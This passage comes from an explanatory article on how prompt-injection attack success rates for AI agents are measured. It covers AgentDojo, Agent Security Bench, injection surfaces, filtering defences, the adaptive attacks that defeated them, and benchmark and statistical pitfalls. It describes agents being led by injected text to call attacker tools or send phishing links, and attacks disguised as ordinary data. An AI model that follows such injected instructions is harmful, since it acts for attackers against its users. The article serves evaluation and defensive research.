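How much this matters depends on who can write the tool's description. If a company wrote its help-desk assistant's email tool itself, the supplier of a warranty leaflet can't edit that tool's description. But a coding agent that loads tools from outside suppliers is exposed on both surfaces.

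Training can also make a model more resistant on one surface but less resistant on another. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic found that training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to follow instructions in text a user had pasted.

The surface also affects which defences look useful. The table shows results for three models on the banking suite.

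| Defence | ASR, output | ASR, description | Benign utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Marking untrusted text | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Filtering tools by their descriptions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's request cut the ASR on outputs by more than 40% but didn't help on descriptions. The tool filter stopped every attack on both surfaces because it removes tools before the model reads about them. It often also removes tools the user needs, which explains its low utility.

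### Predicting the more dangerous surface

Testing every case on both surfaces doubles the number of runs, so the researchers checked whether a model's weaker surface in three AgentDojo suites predicted its weaker surface in the fourth. It did in 40 of 52 combinations of model and suite (76.9%).

Always guessing the tool's output would have been right in 34 of the 52, or 65%, if ties count as correct. The 95% confidence interval for the prediction's accuracy runs from 59.6% to 92.3%, which includes 65%, so the prediction may be no better than this simple guess.

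Choosing the surface by prediction gave an average ASR of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for outputs alone. But in the full results, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 account for the entire gain. For the other 11 models, the average ASR was about 0.9 points lower than with outputs alone. The rule is therefore good at catching a model with an extreme weakness but of little use otherwise.

A short trial is more convincing. When the researchers ran five cases on both surfaces and then used whichever had the higher ASR, the average came to 44.1%. Always using the surface with the higher ASR would have given 46.5%. The trial takes ten runs per model and suite, which almost any team can manage. Results for other developers' models are a poor substitute. When the researchers predicted the surface without any data from the model's own developer, the average ASR fell to 30.5%, well below the figure for outputs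 alone. Predictions based on other results from the same developer did better, at 41.7%.

All of these results come from one family of hostile texts. The researchers also built four simple scenarios outside AgentDojo and tested four of the models on them. Gemini 3 Flash was again weaker on descriptions and GPT-4.1 on outputs, but Llama 3.3 70B had an ASR of 25% on outputs and 75% on descriptions, the reverse of its earlier pattern. Each rate comes from only five repetitions of four scenarios, so the reversal may not be reliable, but it is a reason to run the short trial on the actual product.

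### Injections that deleted the user's task

Moving an attack changes the target deliberately, but benchmarks also contain unintended faults, and fixing them changes the scores. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) audited several agent benchmarks and found two kinds of fault in AgentDojo.

In several tasks, the injection replaced information that the agent needed instead of adding text beside it. In the banking suite's bill-paying task, for example, it replaced the items and amounts on the bill. An agent that ignored the attacker still couldn't pay the bill, so its utility under attack fell even though the attack had failed.

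The other fault is in the programs that check the user's task. In one Slack task, the agent has to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The program requires the colleague's inbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that sends the right summary and one extra message fails.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired both kinds of fault and retested GPT-4o without any defence. Utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. They describe this as an improvement of more than 18%, which is the relative increase; the absolute increase is 11.3 percentage points.

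Part of the increase may come from a changed definition of utility, since AgentDojo's stricter version deliberately excludes runs with harmful side effects. If the extra Slack message contains the attacker's phishing link, many users would consider the run a failure, as the original program scored it. A benchmark can avoid this problem by reporting task completion and harmful side effects separately.

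### Attack tools that the agent never chose

The correction to Agent Security Bench was much larger. In that benchmark, the agent splits each task into two parts and selects tools for each part. The benchmark then adds the attacker's tool to the selection, whether or not the agent chose it, and counts the attack as successful if the agent calls it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose from the full set of tools, including the attack tools, the attack success rate for GPT-4o fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

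They conclude that the benchmark had inflated the ASR, and for an agent that chooses its own tools this is right. But the two figures also measure different things. As with a poisoned document, the attack has to reach the model before the model can follow it:

ASR = P(attack tool selected) × P(called, given selected)

The original benchmark sets the first factor to 1, which is much like pasting a poisoned passage straight into the prompt. Its 73.6% is therefore closer to the risk for a product that always loads every installed tool, while the 9.25% is closer to the risk for a product that selects tools for each task. Neither figure is a good estimate for the other kind of product.

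The benchmark's utility score is also flawed, because it checks only whether the agent called the right tools. Some models scored 100% by calling every available tool at each step. The score ignores the order of calls, so an agent that transfers money before checking the balance gets full marks.

### A simple filter with almost perfect scores

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a simple defence. A separate LLM call receives the user's request and each tool's output, and rewrites the output without anything that looks like an injected instruction. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

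| Benchmark | ASR, no defence | ASR, filter | Benign utility, no defence | Benign utility, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0.0% | 83.0% | 74.1% |
| τ-bench, with added attacks | 56.1% | 0.0% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| InjecAgent, basic attacks | 8.3% | 0.3% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Agent Security Bench | 68.8% | 16.3% | 72.8% | 64.3% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim perfect security on all four benchmarks in their abstract, but the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench was 16.3%. They explain that several of that benchmark's attack tools do something harmless or return text that looks harmless. There is no reason for the filter to remove such text, but the benchmark counts any call to an attack tool as a successful attack. If this explanation is right, a defence would have to block harmless actions to reach 0%.

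The filter is a useful baseline, but its zeros on AgentDojo are also misleading, because they mostly reflect how easy the standard attack is to recognise. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the same filter on AgentDojo's Slack suite in three stages. The standard attack never succeeded. Adding templates that disguise the injection as ordinary information about the data raised the ASR to 12.5%, and adding an LLM that revised its attacks for up to ten rounds raised it to 30%. Against PromptArmor, another LLM-based filter, the ASR rose from 8% after the first stage to 75.5% after the third.

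They recommend that nobody use results from InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench in future security evaluations, and that researchers switch to their repaired version of AgentDojo. The advice on Agent Security Bench is sound for anyone estimating the risk of a particular product. After a switch to the repaired AgentDojo, however, new results will no longer be comparable with those from the original. If a newer model scored five points higher in utility under attack on the repaired version than an older model did on the original, the gain would be meaningless, because the repair alone added 11 points.

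Text benchmarks can also have faulty success rules. SEP, a set of about 9,000 text tasks with one injected instruction each, counts an attack as successful if a particular word appears in the reply. Chen and colleagues read 1,024 replies and found 67 that the rule had wrongly counted as successes, often because the word appeared inside a longer one, as "cat" does in "indicate". They replaced the rule with nine calls to LLM judges, all of which must agree, and found no errors in the same replies.

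### AgentDojo with 629, 949, 97 or 80 cases

Even researchers who don't change AgentDojo's code may run different cases. The original release has 629 cases. Iyer and colleagues still gave that number in 2026, while Peng and colleagues used 949. Damianakis and Psounis ran all 949 against Qwen3.6-35B but only 97 against Claude Haiku 5.5, and Chen and colleagues ran 80 for their strongest attack.

The increase from 629 to 949 cases is entirely in the workspace suite, which grew from 240 to 560. The benchmark still has 97 user tasks, so the suite apparently now has 14 attacker goals instead of six. The suite's share of the benchmark rose from 38% to 59%, and attacks succeed much less often there than in the other suites.

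Changing the selection of test cases changes the overall attack success rate (ASR) even if no agent or attack changes. In the experiment on injection surfaces, GPT-4o's ASR on outputs was 55.6% in banking, 92.0% in Slack, 45.7% in travel and 20.0% in workspace. The table applies these four rates to different selections of cases.

| Selection | Overall ASR |
|---|---|
| 389 cases, without the workspace suite | 61.9% |
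| Average of the four suites, equally weighted | 53.3% |
| 97 cases, one for each user task | 46.8% |
| 629 cases, original version | 45.9% |
| 949 cases, later version | 37.2% |

The same agent can therefore have an ASR of 37% or 62%. The calculation assumes that the new workspace goals are as hard for the attacker as the old ones, which may not be true.

Differences like this probably explain some puzzling published results. For GPT-4o-mini without a defence, *AutoDojo* reports an ASR of 58.6% for AgentDojo's fixed attack on the 389 cases outside workspace. Damianakis and Psounis quote 30.7% for the same model from another paper with a different setup. If the 30.7% covers all 949 cases, a workspace ASR of about 11% would account for the gap. In the surface experiment, that model's ASR in workspace was 10.0%, though with a different hostile text.

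A result labelled "undefended" can also include a defence. Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 26.9% on AgentDojo for their "undefended" model, but they ran all their AgentDojo tests with the user's request repeated after each tool output. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, this measure alone cut the ASR from 57.7% to 27.8%. The models in Chen and colleagues' table can still be compared fairly with each other, because all of them had this defence, but not with another paper's undefended model.

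Defences with the same name may also differ. Peng and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, whose teams share three researchers, both tested Meta-SecAlign on Qwen3.6-27B with six fixed attacks from SEP. The ASR was 28.9% in one paper and 2.9% in the other. Meta-SecAlign is a training method, and each team trained its own model with it. Chen and colleagues also switched off the model's reasoning, while Peng and colleagues' training covered reasoning text. Both teams counted an attack as successful only when several LLM judges agreed, so the judges are unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

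### Sampling error with shared tasks

A smaller selection also makes the result less precise. If cases are independent, the 95% margin of error for a measured rate *p* on *n* cases is approximately

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

| Cases | Margin at an ASR of 10% | Margin at an ASR of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | ±6.6 points | ±11.0 points |
| 97 | ±6.0 points | ±10.0 points |
| 629 | ±2.3 points | ±3.9 points |
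| 949 | ±1.9 points | ±3.2 points |

Chen and colleagues had a good reason to test only 80 of the 949 cases. They allowed up to 800 attempts on each, so the test could take up to 64,000 runs, and the full set could have taken about 759,000. The sample is large enough for their main claim, since the attack succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 63 of the 80 cases and against their own model in seven. But it can't show whether Meta-SecAlign helped at all, because the attack succeeded against the undefended model in 65 cases, only two more.

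The margins in the table are too small, however, because AgentDojo's cases aren't independent. The 949 cases combine 97 user tasks with apparently 35 attacker goals, so each goal appears in about 27 cases. If an agent never carries out a particular goal, such as the Paris hotel booking that GPT-4o couldn't complete, the attack fails in every case with that goal. Those cases therefore provide much less information than the same number of unrelated cases.

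Survey statisticians deal with this using the design effect, the factor by which shared tasks increase the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of cases that share a goal, and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* = 27 and an invented *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 6.2. The 949 cases are then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the margin at an ASR of 50% grows from 3.2 points to 7.9. Shared user tasks would widen the margin further. The 0.2 is not an estimate, but the surface experiment found that results varied more with the combination of model and attacker goal than with the combination of model and surface.

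Testers can estimate the margin without guessing *ρ* or doing new runs. They repeatedly draw whole attacker goals at random from their results, keeping all the cases for each goal, and measure how much the ASR varies between draws. To make the ASR more precise, they need more goals, since extra combinations of the existing ones help much less.

### Results that developers report

Developers' system cards add more differences. The table lists results that Anthropic and Google have published for their own models.

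| Model and setting | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser | Attacks that the model encountered | 8.0% alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constrained coding environment | Attempts, 200 in total | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Success within a stated number of attempts | 0.2% for one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | Scenarios, 129 in total | 0% |
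| Gemini 3.8 Flash, tool use | Scenarios that an adaptive attacker broke within 150 attempts | 40% |

The two Opus 4.5 figures can be compared because Anthropic used the same attacker and varied only the safeguards. Comparing 1.4% for Opus 4.5 with 0% for Opus 5 is less reliable. Both tests used a browser, but one rate counts attacks and the other counts scenarios. If one attack out of 70 works in a scenario, it adds little to the attack rate, but the whole scenario counts as broken in the scenario rate.

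The 40% for Gemini and the 2.0% for Opus 5 can't be compared, because Google's attacker had ten times as many attempts. Unequal tests can sometimes still show which model is more robust, if the model that faced more attempts had the lower attack success rate (ASR), but here it had the higher one. Opus 4.6's result of zero in 200 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%, even if the attempts were independent.

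The benchmark behind Gray Swan's public competition is the best prospect for comparing companies. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use it in their own reports, and Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the competition. Figures from these replays are comparable if the companies used the same attacks, number of attempts per attack, success rule and reasoning setting. The safeguards must also match if the claim is about models, but if it is about finished products, each company should use the safeguards it ships.

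Even then, a set with many attacks developed against one company's model would favour or penalise companies for reasons unrelated to their overall security. The competition's reruns showed that an attack's success depends heavily on the model it was developed against. The organisers could publish a separate ASR for the attacks developed against each model.

Independent researchers who compare companies' models face similar difficulties. On the DecodingTrust-Agent Platform, Chen and colleagues compared their own model's ASR of 7.6% with 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 8.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The three models ran in different harnesses (QwenAgent, OpenClaw and Claude Code). The 8.1% comes from the platform's own paper, whereas Chen and colleagues left out 160 of the platform's 1,998 cases because they couldn't reproduce the macOS and Windows environments. Their model's ASR would have been 7.0% if none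 of the omitted attacks had worked and 15.0% if all of them had. The half-point difference from Opus 4.6 is therefore no evidence about which model is safer.

### Running the same cases on both targets

The easiest remedy is to run identical cases on both targets and compare the results case by case. If attacks succeed in 30 of 200 cases against one assistant and 20 of 200 against another, a tester who compares only the totals will find a difference of 5 percentage points with a margin of error of 6.5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

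Now suppose that both assistants failed in 18 of the same cases. Only the first failed in another 12, and only the second in another two. The other 168 cases, in which neither failed, don't help to separate the assistants. For this paired comparison, the margin is

1.96 × √(12 + 2 − (12 − 2)² / 200) / 200 = 3.6 points.

The difference is now clearly larger than its margin, without any extra runs. The surface experiment used this design, running each model on the same cases with the text in both places.

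A paired comparison needs a result for every case, so it is easy to add later if the tester kept them. In Damianakis and Psounis's tests, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded in 10.4% of 949 cases with Qwen3.6-35B and 4.1% of 97 cases with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku rate is based on four successes, and its 95% interval extends to about 10%. Looking up Qwen's results on the same 97 cases would give a fairer comparison without any new tests.

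Comparing two targets works best when the same attacks make sense on both. A tester can run identical cases on two models inside one help-desk assistant, but can't run cases that send data out by email on an assistant without an email tool.

### Fixed versions and shared adapters

Naming the exact version prevents some of the confusion. Damianakis and Psounis state that they used version 1.2.2 of AgentDojo, and the researchers who ran the surface experiment list the exact identifier of every model. But they had also corrected three of the banking suite's success checks, so their experiment didn't use standard AgentDojo. Testers should therefore publish their modified code along with the version number.

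Keeping a benchmark at one version causes few problems at first, but it preserves that version's faults. When maintainers repair a benchmark, they can run a few models on the old and new versions and publish both sets of results, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues did for GPT-4o. Results from one model aren't enough to convert other models' scores, because a repair that adds 11 points to one model's utility may add two to another's.

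A shared adapter is a small program that connects any attacker to a benchmark. In Damianakis and Psounis's design, the adapter lists the cases, puts the attacker's text in the right place, runs the agent once and reports whether the attack succeeded. With an adapter for each benchmark, their attacker ran unchanged on AgentDojo and IPI Arena, the public release of Gray Swan's scenarios.

An adapter takes some programming for each benchmark and has to be updated when the benchmark changes. It also leaves each benchmark's success rules unchanged. An attack on AgentDojo succeeds if the final data meet the attacker's goal, but in most IPI Arena scenarios the agent must also hide what it did. The two benchmarks' success rates therefore measure different things, even when they are reported through the same adapter.

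### A few shared scenarios to link two scales

Two organisations may have good reasons to use different scenarios, such as keeping their own scenarios secret. They could still run a small set of shared scenarios and use it to convert results from one scale to the other. Schools use a similar method to compare exam results from different years.

Suppose two laboratories each test a different model on their own scenarios and on a shared set. Both models have an ASR of 10% on the shared set. On the laboratories' own scenarios, the first model has an ASR of 10% and the second has 25%. The models look equally vulnerable on the shared set, so the second laboratory's own attacks are probably harder to resist. An ASR of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so those attacks triple the odds of success.

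The second laboratory then finds an ASR of 20% for another model on its own set. The odds are 1 to 4, and dividing them by three gives 1 to 12, or an ASR of 7.7% on the first laboratory's scale.

The calculation assumes that moving to the harder set multiplies every model's odds by the same factor. That assumption failed in the surface experiment. The researchers fitted one statistical model in which changing the surface had the same effect on every LLM's log-odds, and another in which the effect could differ. The second fitted the results far better, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 1,036 for 12 extra parameters. Moving from tool outputs to tool descriptions makes Gemini 3 Flash much more vulnerable and GPT-4.1 much less, so no single factor can convert results from one surface to the other. Linking is therefore only plausible between tests with the same injection surface and similar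 tools, and the laboratories should check the link with several models.

A factor estimated from a few shared scenarios is also imprecise. If attacks succeed in 5 of 50 shared scenarios, the true ASR could be from about 4% to 21%. Choosing scenarios in which attacks succeed about half the time would make the estimate more precise, but such scenarios become rarer as models improve. The shared set must stay the same to be useful, so developers may eventually train on it, which risks overfitting, as with any public target.

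Gray Swan's competition organisers reran successful attacks on many models, which shows that testing many models with a shared set of attacks is practical. They didn't use the results to convert scores between benchmarks, but rerunning the same attacks on a second benchmark's agents could make that possible.

### What to report with each rate

Some remedies require no further tests. A short list of facts beside each ASR would let readers recognise most of the mismatches above:

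- the benchmark's version, any changes to its code, and how many cases, user tasks and attacker goals the test used
- how the tester chose the cases and whether the average gives equal weight to cases or to suites
- the injection surface and who could write there
- the model's exact version, its reasoning setting and the harness
- every defence that was on, including changes to the prompt
- the attacker, the number of attempts, and whether the rate counts attempts, attacks or scenarios
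- the success rule and how often it was wrong in a hand-checked sample
- benign utility, and the results for each case

A tester can write most of this down in less than a day. Publishing the results for each case is the most useful item on the list, because other researchers can then apply their own weights and compare the same cases. Developers who want to keep their scenarios secret can publish numbered results without the text of the attacks. They may be more reluctant to describe their safeguards in detail, since an attacker could use the description, but stating which safeguards were on would be enough for most comparisons.

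### Joint tests by government institutes

A list of facts to report works only if developers follow it. Government institutes could instead run the same procedure on several companies' models. They have no product to sell, and companies might give them access to models with the safeguards both on and off, which outside researchers seldom get.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly developed the attacks that raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo's workspace suite from 11% to 81%. The exercise covered only one model from one company, so it showed that two institutes can develop attacks together, but not that they can rank developers.

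A comparison between companies would take much more work. The institutes would need skilled red teamers, similar access to every model, and enough time before each release to finish the tests. They would also have to spend equal effort on each model, since a team that spent two weeks on one and two days on another would make the second look safer. Effort would be easier to equalise if the institutes used the same automated attacker on every model and added human red teamers for an equal number of hours.

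Companies may agree to such tests only if the results stay private, and then the public still couldn't compare the models. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the rates and the list of facts but keep the attacks secret. Gray Swan's competition already ran 13 models from several developers through the same scenarios and published the rates, so an institute's main obstacles are access and staff, not method.
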